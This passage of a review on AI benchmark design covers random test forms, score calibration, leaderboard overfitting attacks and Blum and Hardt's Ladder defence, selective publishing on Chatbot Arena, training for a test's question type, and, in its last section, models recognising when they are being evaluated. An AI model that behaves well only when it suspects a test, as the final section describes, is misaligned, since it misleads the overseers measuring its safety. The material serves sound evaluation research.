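of their items. Suppose the mathematics pool has 700 algebra items and 300 geometry items. The overlap is then (50²/700 + 50²/300) / 100, or 11.9%, compared with 10% for a draw without quotas. Each geometry item appears in 17% of forms and each algebra item in 7%, so the evaluator should write more geometry items first.

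### What separate forms cost

Suppose that model A would answer 80% of a pool correctly and model B 82%, and that each answers 200 items. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is p(1 − p), which is 0.160 for A and 0.148 for B. If the models sit separate random forms, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√((0.160 + 0.148) / 200) = 0.039

On a shared form, both models face the same hard items, so much of the luck of the draw cancels out. If their item scores have a correlation of 0.6, the covariance is 0.6 × √(0.160 × 0.148) = 0.092, and the standard error is

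√((0.160 + 0.148 − 2 × 0.092) / 200) = 0.025

The variance is 2.5 times as large on separate forms, so they need 2.5 times as many items for the same precision. Neither design could reliably detect a two-point gap with 200 items. The models would need about 1,200 items on a shared form, or 3,100 each on separate forms, for that gap to equal two standard errors.

For two models with similar scores, the ratio is roughly 1/(1 − r), where r is the correlation between their item scores. It is 1.4 when r is 0.3 and 5 when r is 0.8. Separate forms are therefore worst for comparing models that succeed and fail on the same items, such as two versions of one model.

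Separate forms can also be worse for secrecy, because an evaluator would have to send each developer 500 items to match a shared form of 200. If all the models are ready at the same time, it is better to test them on one new form and then retire it. Separate forms make more sense when developers come back at different times and an old form may have leaked.

### Recovering some of the precision

Difficulty quotas remove some of the luck in a random draw. Suppose the pool divides equally into easy, medium and hard items. Model A answers 98%, 90% and 52% of these correctly, and model B answers 99%, 92% and 55%. If every test form takes a third of its items from each group, the standard error of the difference between the models' scores falls from 0.039 to 0.034.

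Anchor items, which appear on both forms, also help. If 50 of the 200 items are anchors, the evaluator can compare the models directly on those and give that comparison extra weight because it is more precise per item. The standard error is then 0.033.

A third option, which doesn't require A and B to share any items, is to run an open-weight reference model on the whole pool. If it does worse on A's form than on the pool as a whole, A's form was probably hard, and the evaluator raises A's score accordingly. If the reference model's item scores correlate at 0.6 with those of A and B, the standard error is 0.031.

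| Design | Standard error with 200 items per model | Items per model to match a 200-item shared form |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forms, simple random draw | 0.039 | 500 |
| Separate forms, three difficulty quotas | 0.034 | 370 |
| A quarter of the items shared | 0.033 | 360 |
| Separate forms, adjusted with a reference model | 0.031 | 320 |
| Shared form | 0.025 | 200 |

These gains don't simply add up, because all three methods partly correct for the same differences in difficulty.

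Testing agencies mainly use anchors for equating, which means adjusting scores for differences in difficulty between forms. If two groups do equally well on the anchors but one does five points worse on the rest of its form, that form is probably about five points harder.

This depends on the anchors staying secret, but they are the most exposed items in the pool because they appear on every form. A leak can also distort scores on the other items. Suppose new models would solve 60% of the items without a leak, but have learned the anchors and get 90% of those right. An evaluator who doesn't know about the leak will conclude that the new items are unusually hard and raise the models' scores on them to about 90%.

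Replacing some of the anchors each time reduces this problem. Using reference models avoids it, because they can take every form without tiring or remembering it. Li and colleagues used this approach, known as common-person linking, to put the items of their adaptive test, ATLAS, on one scale. Every model in their calibration data had answered every item.

### Scoring different forms on one scale

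*Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) argued that item response theory would allow direct comparisons between AI systems that had answered different items, because it accounts for the difficulty of each item. That is true only if something links the items to a common scale. If two groups of models answer different sets of items, a higher score in one group could mean stronger models or easier items. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty in one group changes none of the theory's predictions, so the answers alone can't show which explanation is right.

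In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave 93 models separate random questions from each of 18 tasks, with no link between the models' tests, and estimated their scores on the full tasks. With eight questions per task, the plain average was off by 0.092 on a scale from 0 to 1. Item response theory was off by 0.343, hardly better than it did with a single question. Their own method, which also compares how models answer similar questions, reduced the error to 0.073 when combined with the plain average. Links are often missing in practice. In a public collection of results from 165 models, 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common.

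The theory works much better when the evaluator has already calibrated the items. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of items in six benchmarks. They then tested versions of six other models saved at different points in training. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, always gives the most informative remaining item next. They judged it by how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that measures the same ability. The table gives the average prediction error in ranks.

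| Items | Random items, plain average | Random items, item response theory | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

At every test length, most of the improvement came from the scoring, so an evaluator who prefers random forms for security can still get most of the benefit. Choosing items adaptively mattered more for keeping scores steady from one saved version to the next. It also selected fewer mislabelled items, because these tend to discriminate poorly. A 100-item adaptive test of MMLU contained 0.01 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.75 in a random one.

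### A medical test calibrated on students

In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a secret bank of 2,815 questions from a Chinese examination for medical students. More than 40,000 students had already answered them, which gave precise estimates of difficulty. Each of 38 models took both the whole bank and an adaptive test, which stopped when the standard error of the estimate of the model's ability fell to 0.3, on a scale where the students' abilities have a standard deviation of about 1.

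The adaptive test used 37 items on average and took about eight minutes instead of nearly seven hours. Its estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. In simulations, adaptive selection needed about a third fewer items than random selection (58 versus 89) to reach a similar precision. The rest of the reduction from 2,815 items came from accepting a less precise estimate.

Zheng and colleagues also report that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full bank. That is hard to believe, because 27 of the 37 pairs of neighbouring models were no more than 0.1 apart on the full bank, and errors of about 0.3 should have swapped many of them. The correlation may be too high for the same reason, so the study is better evidence for the savings than for the accuracy of the rankings.

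The full-bank test also revealed all 2,815 questions to the developers whose models ran on their own servers.

### Smaller versions of a benchmark

Benchmark compression estimates a model's score on a whole benchmark from part of it. Many methods choose one small subset and give it to every model. This keeps the precision of a shared test but exposes the same items every time.

Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on such methods. They found that on some popular benchmarks, less than 20% of the items can give results close to the full score, but no percentage is safe in every case. The number of items needed depends on how small a difference matters and how strongly the models' results are correlated. A subset can preserve the overall ranking and still reverse the order of two models with close scores, so Ling and colleagues advise leaving a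 comparison unresolved when the items can't separate the models.

*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) measured how far apart two models must be for a subset of a benchmark to rank them consistently. With ten items chosen from MMLU by a method called tinyBenchmarks, the models had to be 12.5 percentage points apart. With 500 items, the required gap was two points, the same as for a random sample.

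More elaborate methods can improve on random selection when the new models resemble the old ones. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, chose items that predicted the full score without duplicating each other's information, then used regression to estimate that score. On benchmarks marked right or wrong, this beat methods based on item response theory when there were 30 or 50 calibration models. It also tended to choose the same items each time, which makes models easier to compare but the items harder to keep secret. A simpler method in *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) builds a nearly random subset using results from only five models. It performed comparably to the strongest alternatives, even when those used results from hundreds or thousands of models.

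### Where the assumptions fail for models

Educational testing usually has many test-takers and few items. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) points out that AI evaluation often has tens of thousands of items but only tens or hundreds of models. If half the test-takers get an item right, the standard error of that share is 0.25 percentage points with 40,000 students and 5 points with 100 models. With so few models, item response theory becomes unstable if it uses only whether each answer was right. The paper proposes also using which wrong option each model chose.

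Models are also less independent than students, because many are variants of the same base model. Results from a hundred variants of one model reveal little about which items are hard for another family. When Helm and colleagues predicted a model's score, they therefore excluded every other model by its developer. When Bowyer and colleagues held out whole families, their method generally still outperformed the alternatives, but by a smaller margin.

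Using a single score also means assuming that the test measures a single ability. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, show that a plain average captures all the information in the answers about a model's ability only if the items measure one ability and discriminate equally well. Models that do well on one item should then tend to do well on any other. Truong and colleagues flagged items that broke this pattern, and experts found faults in up to 84% of them. Removing such items from a pool before drawing forms is worthwhile, but a sound item can also break the pattern if it measures a different ability from the rest.

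If a model is good at algebra and bad at geometry, its score depends on the mix of items it gets. Content quotas keep that mix the same on every random form. An adaptive test needs them too, since the most informative items may not represent the whole benchmark. *Position* (2025) notes that item response theory can give different ability estimates to two models with the same accuracy. If both models get eight out of ten items right, the one that missed the two least discriminating items gets the higher estimate. An evaluator should therefore say whether a ranking uses accuracy or ability estimates.

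The most serious problem is that an item's difficulty changes between generations of models. An item that needs long multiplication may be hard for older models and trivial for a new one that can run code. If a form contains many such items, an adjustment based on the older models will overrate the new one.

Calibration also fails at the top of the scale. Hofmann and colleagues point out that if none of the calibration models solved a group of items, all of those items get the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test quickly moves a stronger model to that group, but the difficulty estimates don't show which of its items are harder. In the medical test, 14 of the 38 models had abilities above 1.44, the difficulty of the hardest item. The best model, OpenAI's o1, had an ability of 2.25. It answered 73 items, about twice the average, and got 90% right.

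Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their subsets for models much stronger or weaker than the calibration models. One remedy is to add harder items and calibrate again. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes generating new items near the limit of a model's ability when existing items are too easy or too hard, and placing the new items on the same scale.

A plain random sample needs no calibration. Its average estimates the score on the whole pool without bias, however unusual the model is, and its standard error is easy to calculate. Ling and colleagues note that random sampling can remain competitive when new models are much better than old ones. When Bowyer and colleagues predicted stronger models' scores from weaker models' results, the best method used a statistical correction of this kind rather than relying on the old patterns alone. For a model that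 may be far ahead of its predecessors, the safest choice is a large random sample or a new form that its rivals also sit.

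## Does secrecy help once developers know what kind of question to expect?

Secrecy stops developers from training on the exact questions in a test, but they can still train for that kind of question. Developers can also learn something about a hidden test's answers from their scores, and those who can test many models in private can choose to publish only the luckiest result. In theory, hiding what a test covers can push developers to improve their models more broadly, but only if they expect the test to be broad.

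### What scores reveal about a hidden test

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, gives participants the test questions but not the answers. Participants submit predicted answers, and a public leaderboard shows each submission's score on part of the test. Kaggle keeps the rest for the final ranking.

Participants can climb such a leaderboard without solving anything. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on a test in which each question has two possible answers:

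1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score 50% or more.
3. Answer each question the way most of the kept lists do.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these advantages. With 200 hidden questions and 100 random lists, the final list would score about 65% on them and 50% on any other questions. This is an extreme case of adaptive overfitting, in which participants use earlier scores to design later submissions until the hidden questions are no longer an independent check.

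Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder algorithm, tells participants less about their scores. They describe it in terms of errors, but it works the same way with accuracy:

1. The organizer chooses a step size, such as 0.02.
2. When a submission arrives, the program calculates its accuracy on the hidden questions.
3. If that beats the participant's best published score by more than the step size, the program rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of 0.02 and publishes it.
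4. Otherwise the program shows the previous best score again.

Suppose a participant's best score is 0.70. Submissions with accuracies of 0.715 and 0.40 both get the reply "0.70", while one with an accuracy of 0.727 gets "0.72". The published score can rise only about 50 times before it reaches 1, so the participant learns almost nothing from most replies.

With ordinary scores, the attack's gain grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden questions. The Ladder's worst-case error grows with ∛(log(k)/n). Going from 100 submissions to 1,600 quadruples the attack's gain but raises the Ladder's worst-case error by only 17%.

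A fixed step size may not suit a whole competition, so Blum and Hardt also let the program set it. This version requires a new submission to beat the previous best by more than the standard error of the difference between their scores. For example, if exactly one of the two submissions is right on 40 of 200 questions, the new one must answer at least seven more questions correctly than the previous best. When Blum and Hardt used this version to rescore 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, the rankings hardly changed. That competition had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest.

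The original algorithm contains no randomness. The textbook version by Stanford AIMS Lab adds random noise to the margin that a new score must beat, so that the published scores depend very little on any single item. The textbook also describes an extension that adds a public set of items. If a model does about equally well on the public and hidden items, the evaluator publishes only its score on the public ones. With a margin three times the scale of the noise, a developer who isn't gaming the test would get the score on the hidden items in only about 5% of rounds.

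The Ladder assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

For language models, the Ladder is most useful when the evaluator runs the model, because developers who run the model themselves can keep the questions. The Ladder would also mislead anyone choosing between a company's last model and a worse new one, because it shows the same score for both.

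### Picking the luckiest of several attempts

Blum and Hardt prove that no scoring method can reduce the worst-case error below a level that grows with √(log(k)/n). This holds even if the participant prepares every submission before seeing any scores, because the best of many results tends to be partly due to luck.

Suppose a developer has ten models that would each answer 80% of a large pool of items correctly, and each is tested on a different random set of 200 items from that pool. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. The highest of the ten scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so a developer who publishes only that score can expect to report about 84%. A rival with a single model whose true accuracy is 82% would usually appear worse.

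Random forms increase this advantage because the ten scores differ more from one another than they would on a shared form. The last column below assumes a correlation of 0.6 between the models' item scores, as in the previous section.

| Models tried in private | Expected gain from luck, separate random forms | Expected gain from luck, one shared form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 points | 1.0 |
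| 5 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 27 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 6.4 | 4.0 |

A developer could submit the same model ten times. If the model always gives the same answers, the developer gains nothing when all the submissions share a form, but gains 4.4 points when each gets a separate one.

Longer forms reduce the gain slowly, since halving it takes four times as many items. A better remedy is for the evaluator to let the developer choose a model, test that model again on new items, and publish only the second result. The expected score is then 80%, however many models the developer tried. Kaggle's final ranking works similarly.

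### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users type any prompt they like, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. These votes determine each model's score on a public leaderboard.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and could choose which to publish. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

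The researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much luck affects scores. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena correctly pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the statistical uncertainty, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a company that picks the best of many scores benefits from that uncertainty. If these are the usual 95% margins, the top scorer among 27 identical models would gain about 20 points from luck.

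The two sides disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simulated variants also differed in skill, so only part of the simulated gain came from luck, and only that part would fade as new users voted. LMArena considers it a good thing if its site helps companies find their best model.

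LMArena first replied that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison thought this missed the point, because companies can still keep their best score and hide the rest, which the public could have used to judge how well those companies build useful models. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to perhaps three private variants at a time.

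Arena has adopted neither proposal. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies may still test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. Arena now marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. New votes are the right way to correct for luck, but they correct for it fully only if they replace the old ones. If Arena averages the two together, it needs as many new votes as old ones to halve the bias.

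### Training for the kind of question

Arena's users can ask anything, but some of their questions recur, which makes them easier to prepare for. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. Companies that run their own models also receive every prompt the site sends to those models. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data.

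To find out how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, each with a different share of Arena conversations in its training data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o to compare its replies with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
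|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. The MMLU result is weak evidence for that, because a model can become much better at conversation without learning more academic facts. LMArena objects that no human voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with the site's own, but training that raises a model's ArenaHard score may not raise its Arena score equally. The experiment is good evidence that training on data from a test's source helps on new questions from that source, but it doesn't show how many places a company could gain on the leaderboard.

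Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt called this sort of preparation "training on the test task" in 2024. It differs from contamination because the developer never needs to see a test item. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes one way to do it. The researchers scored documents by similarity to benchmark examples, trained a simple classifier to recognise the most similar tenth, and used it to choose the training text.

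Replacing the questions doesn't help if the new ones come from the same source. Suppose a mathematics test consists of 80% competition problems and 20% everyday problems, while users ask about 30% competition problems and 70% everyday problems. A developer can build either of two models.

| Model | Competition problems | Everyday problems | Expected test score | Average in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
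| Specialist | 90% | 50% | 82% | 62% |
| Generalist | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A developer who wants the highest score builds the specialist. If the evaluator writes a new test every month with the same mix of questions, no item leaks, but the expected scores are still 82% and 75%. As Stanford AIMS Lab explains, the harm depends on how much the test's mix differs from that of real use, not on how often the evaluator replaces the items.

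Unequal preparation can also distort comparisons between models. A model may rank high on one mathematics test and low on a similar one because its developer prepared it for the first. One remedy is to give every model the same preparation before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) does this with a short round of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training data. Afterward, models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two tests of math word problems, agreed much more closely. The method requires training the models, which outside evaluators can rarely do with commercial ones. It also measures how good a model is after extra training, but a user might want to know how good it is without any.

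### A game between evaluator and developer

If developers train for what they expect, an evaluator can try to influence their expectations. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, analyse this as a game with three stages:

1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score.
2. The developer chooses a model.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks, at random if the rules say so, and publishes the score.

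The developer wants the highest score, while the evaluator wants the highest average performance over all tasks, weighted by how much each task matters in real use. Neither side knows every task that matters.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer gains nothing by improving on any others. Truong and colleagues prove that any such test can fail. Their proof adds one task outside the set that matters a great deal and favours a different model. This shows that a test with missing tasks can't guarantee the best result, but not that every published test misleads developers. The evaluator may be unable to add the missing tasks because it doesn't know about them.

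Now suppose the evaluator keeps its tasks secret and scores the model on one of them, drawn at random. The developer's best choice is the model with the highest expected score, given how likely it thinks each task is. In the mathematics example, a developer who expects equal numbers of competition and everyday problems would predict 70% for the specialist and 75% for the generalist, so it would build the generalist. The evaluator gets the better model even though 80% of its problems come from competitions. If it had published the problems, the developer would have built the specialist.

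Secrecy matters more here than randomness. If the evaluator published its whole pool and then drew from it at random, the specialist's expected score would be 82%, so the developer would build the specialist. A random draw from a known pool encourages breadth only within that pool. In a single round, a fixed test works as well as a random one, but only if it stays secret, as Stanford AIMS Lab also notes.

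Economists have found similar results for hidden scoring rules. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) studied an employer who rewards work on several measures and can hide how much each one counts. Hiding the weights makes workers spread their effort across the measures. This can serve the employer better than any open rule when the workers dislike risk and know more than the employer about which measures suit them.

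### How good is the guarantee?

Truong and colleagues prove that the evaluator's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4B × D

B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a single task. Each task has two weights, one from the developer's beliefs about the test and one from its importance in real use. D is the distance between these two sets of weights, calculated as half the sum of their absolute differences across tasks. It is 0 if the weights match exactly and 1 if no task has a positive weight in both sets.

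When D is 0, the developer knows what matters, expects the test to cover it in proportion, and builds the best possible model, so the loss is 0. The bound of 4B × D is uninformative once D exceeds a quarter, because it is then larger than B, and the loss can never exceed B. In the mathematics example, a developer who correctly expects 80% competition problems has a D of 0.5. B is 0.25, from the everyday problems, so the bound is 0.50, while the actual loss is 75% − 62%, or 0.13. A tighter proof would replace the 4 with a 2, because two models' scores on a task differ by at most B in either direction, but the bound would still be uninformative once D exceeds a half.

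Repeated tests gradually reveal what the evaluator's tasks are like. If each round reveals k tasks, the developer has seen kt of them after t rounds. Writing |F| for the number of tasks that exist, Truong and colleagues give this bound on the loss:

4B × kt / (kt + |F|)

This bound also exceeds B quickly, once kt is more than a third of |F|. With |F| = 400 tasks and k = 32 per round, the bound is 0.30B after one round and 0.97B after four, and it is uninformative from the fifth round on. With one task per round, the bound stays informative for 133 rounds.

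The proof also needs a stronger assumption than the one in the theorem. It gives the developer's initial beliefs the weight of |F| earlier observations, so new evidence changes them slowly. In the theorem, those beliefs have the weight of only one observation. The same reasoning then gives 4B × kt / (kt + 1), which is already 2B after a single task. The leak in the formula is therefore slow only if the developer is slow to change its beliefs, but a real developer who saw ten competition problems in a row would probably change its plans.

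### The MMLU-Pro simulation

Truong and colleagues also simulated the game with data from MMLU-Pro. They used the answers of 48 models to estimate which of eight underlying skills each task requires, then took a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator had only the 90 tasks that required none of four hidden skills. They represented each simulated model as a division of a fixed budget among the eight skills, so improving one skill left less for the others.

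When the evaluator published its tasks, developers did worse by society's standard than they could have, no matter how many tasks it published. When it used a hidden random task, developers who knew of all eight skills and had enough tasks of their own came close to the best possible result. The simulation assumes that these developers expect the hidden skills to come up, which is the assumption a sceptic would doubt most. The experiment involved no training of real models, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

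The repeated version ran for 200 rounds. When the evaluator kept the same mix of tasks, the loss grew faster if each round revealed more tasks, as the theory predicts. But the loss stayed below 0.006 in the runs with 1 to 32 tasks per round, far below the bound in most of them. With 32 tasks per round, the bound was too loose after five rounds to rule out any possible loss. Another chart covers up to 64 tasks per round, and its highest marked total, 7.8 over 200 rounds, implies an average loss of about 0.04. The bound is therefore a poor guide to how much loss leakage causes, even in a simulation built on the bound's own assumptions.

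### Moving the target

Since developers eventually learn what a test covers, Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep updating the test to better match real use. In each round, the evaluator looks for an important kind of task that the test rarely includes, and adds more tasks like it. It could find these gaps through users' complaints, reviews of which languages and skills the test covers, or changes in ranking when it leaves some tasks out.

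If a share ρ of the mix changes each round, the original mix has a weight of (1 − ρ)^t after t rounds, which is 12% after 20 rounds at 10% per round. By then, what the developer learned early on is mostly out of date, and learning the new mix does less harm because it is closer to what people need. In the simulation, the loss rose at first and then fell, and it fell further with faster changes. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely changing them, as the researchers say many benchmarks do.

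This differs from ordinary rotation, which replaces items but keeps the same mix of question types, and it is much harder. HELM, Stanford's public evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. The evaluator must also know which tasks matter in real use, and the original problem was that it didn't know this.

Fewer tasks per round leak less but make scores noisier. Truong and colleagues derive a best number by adding the variance of the score to the loss from leakage:

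k = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks. For single right-or-wrong items at 80% accuracy, σ is 0.4. With 400 tasks and a 10% change per round, the formula gives an optimum of about three items. A score from three items has a standard error of 23 percentage points, which is too noisy to compare models. The optimum is so low because the formula adds a variance, which is a squared quantity, to an unsquared loss and weights them equally. An evaluator who cares about rankings should give noise far more weight.

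The formula also did poorly in the researchers' own simulations, which used a σ of about 1.4. It gave about 10 tasks when 3 worked best, and about 12 when 34 worked best, though the researchers note that many values did almost equally well in the second case.

### Should benchmarks be secret?

When a test is secret, outsiders can't repeat the evaluation, look for wrong answers in the key or see whether a test of "reasoning" mostly asks for facts. The last two sections on items described how often published benchmarks have such faults, which researchers could find only because the items were available.

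Secrecy can also hide conflicts of interest. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues give the example of Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards called SEAL and also sells training data to developers. Even if no test item reaches a customer, the training data may resemble the test, because the same company designed both and the same people may have worked on them. Scale's customers would then have an advantage that outsiders could not detect.

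Supporters of full openness argue that hiding any part of an evaluation favours developers with privileged access, and that evaluators should counter contamination by continually adding new material. HELM comes close to full openness, publishing nearly all its prompts, model outputs and scoring programs but withholding some medical items to protect patients. Others argue that models can memorize so much that only complete secrecy keeps scores meaningful, even if nobody can reproduce them.

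Truong and colleagues propose a compromise in which the evaluator keeps a benchmark's content private but publishes its design. The content includes the questions, answers and marking rules, and the design includes what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. They cite the SAT as an example to follow, because its maker keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. NIST, a government institute with no product of its own to promote, similarly tests face-recognition systems on images that the companies never see, then publishes detailed results, including differences in error rates between demographic groups.

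The weakness of this compromise is that developers can learn from detailed specifications what kind of question to expect. SAT preparation courses depend on such specifications. Publishing the design gives up some of the uncertainty that encourages breadth in the evaluation game. This does less harm if the published description is broad and accurate, since developers who train for everything in it are doing what the evaluator wants. But if the description is broad and the items are narrow, developers will learn from their scores which parts they can neglect.

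Stanford AIMS Lab goes further with its proposed construct-validity protocol. The evaluator publishes a precise definition of the ability it wants to measure and one or more public benchmarks that developers can practise on, but keeps the real test items and the process that generates them secret. For mathematics, GSM8K could be the public benchmark and a private set of competition problems could be the real test.

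The public benchmark can also help detect gaming. Suppose models that score 85% on it usually score about 60% on the private test, but a new model with the same public score gets 48%. With 200 private items, the standard error of the new model's private score is about 3.5 points, so the 12-point gap is unlikely to be bad luck. The developer may have trained for the public benchmark without improving the underlying ability.

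A gap still does not prove gaming, because a model can be good at school problems and bad at competition ones even if its developer did not game the benchmark. The check can also miss gaming if most developers train for the public benchmark, because the usual relationship between the two scores then includes the effect and no single model stands out. An evaluator could estimate the relationship from models that finished training before the public benchmark appeared, although those models soon become too weak to be a good guide. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the protocol as an aspiration and says researchers still need to establish how well performance on public benchmarks predicts performance on private ones.

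## Can a model tell from regularities that it is being tested?

Recent models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and some mention it while they work. Researchers know much less about how much this changes the models' behavior. Changing the names and wording in an invented scenario does little to disguise it. Models could barely recognize test cases built from real work as tests, but real work seldom contains the dangerous situations that safety tests examine.

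This channel reveals only that the situation is a test, whereas the others lead a test-taker to the right answer or a high mark. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". It does little harm when an evaluator wants to know the most a model can do, because the evaluator wants the model to try harder. It matters when the evaluator wants to know what a model tends to do, such as whether it would sabotage its employer's work, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is.

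### When recognition distorts a result

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share a of test runs and a share b of real sessions. It misbehaves at the rate r_s when it suspects a test and r_n when it doesn't. Then

rate in the test − rate in real use = (a − b) × (r_s − r_n)

If a model suspects a test in 40% of test runs and 1% of real sessions, and misbehaves 1% of the time when suspicious and 5% otherwise, the evaluator will measure a misbehaviour rate of 3.4% when the real rate is about 5%. The measurement would be accurate if suspicion didn't change the model's behaviour, even if the model recognised every test. It would also be accurate if the model were equally suspicious of tests and real work.

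### Recognising a test when asked

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which came from tests. The models cited cues such as multiple-choice format and answers that a program could check. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives the scores as about 0.83 for leading models and 0.92 for people. Each score is the chance that a random test transcript is rated more likely to be a test than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5.

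The wording of the question can affect such results. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) therefore asks a judge model 20 questions about each transcript and calculates the share of answers that point to a test. Seventeen of the questions are directly about whether it is a test, and three are about signs such as whether the conversation seems to have arisen naturally.

Asking a model whether it is being tested also prompts it to consider that possibility. A high score shows that cues exist and that the model can use them, but the model may never consider them while doing a task.

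### Saying so, and thinking so

Evaluators can instead count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it might be in a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, did this for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In scenarios that gave models a chance to sabotage safety research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering and 26.5% when it didn't. The corresponding figures for a preview version of the newer Claude Opus 4.5 were 17.1% and 12.7%. Yet the Opus model was slightly better at recognising these tests when asked, so a model can mention testing less often without being worse at recognising it.

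More remarks don't always mean more recognition either. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more remarks than Opus 4.6, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them.

Some researchers therefore look inside the model. RoboRhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026), a blog post, describes an Anthropic tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. The tool indicated that Claude believed it was in a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of real sessions. If the translations are accurate, these percentages are rough values for a and b in the formula, but they don't show whether the belief affected Claude's work.

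### Is it the test or the format?

Many studies of internal awareness use a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Researchers usually build one by contrasting benchmark questions with ordinary chats, which differ in much more than purpose. Devbunova separated format from purpose in a study of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Type of prompt | Standard probe classifies as a test | Probe trained on all four types |
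|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test dialogues in conversational form | 0% | 100% |
| Real requests in their original form | 0% | 0% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to detect the layout of a benchmark. Rewriting real requests in an academic tone without changing their layout barely changed its output.

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept, but it may have learned the quirks of the four sources instead. One model wrote all the benchmark-style versions of real requests, and all the conversational tests came from one collection. The second probe also classified every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench, two well-known safety tests, as ordinary use.

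Comparisons between models are even less reliable. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built probes from 36 pairs of wordings, each with one prompt that announced a test and one that suggested ordinary use. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between a model's size and its awareness score ranged from +0.94 to −0.82 when only the ordinary-use wording changed. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. Adding test items hardly made the comparison more reliable, but adding wordings did, much as new templates add more information than new versions of an old one.

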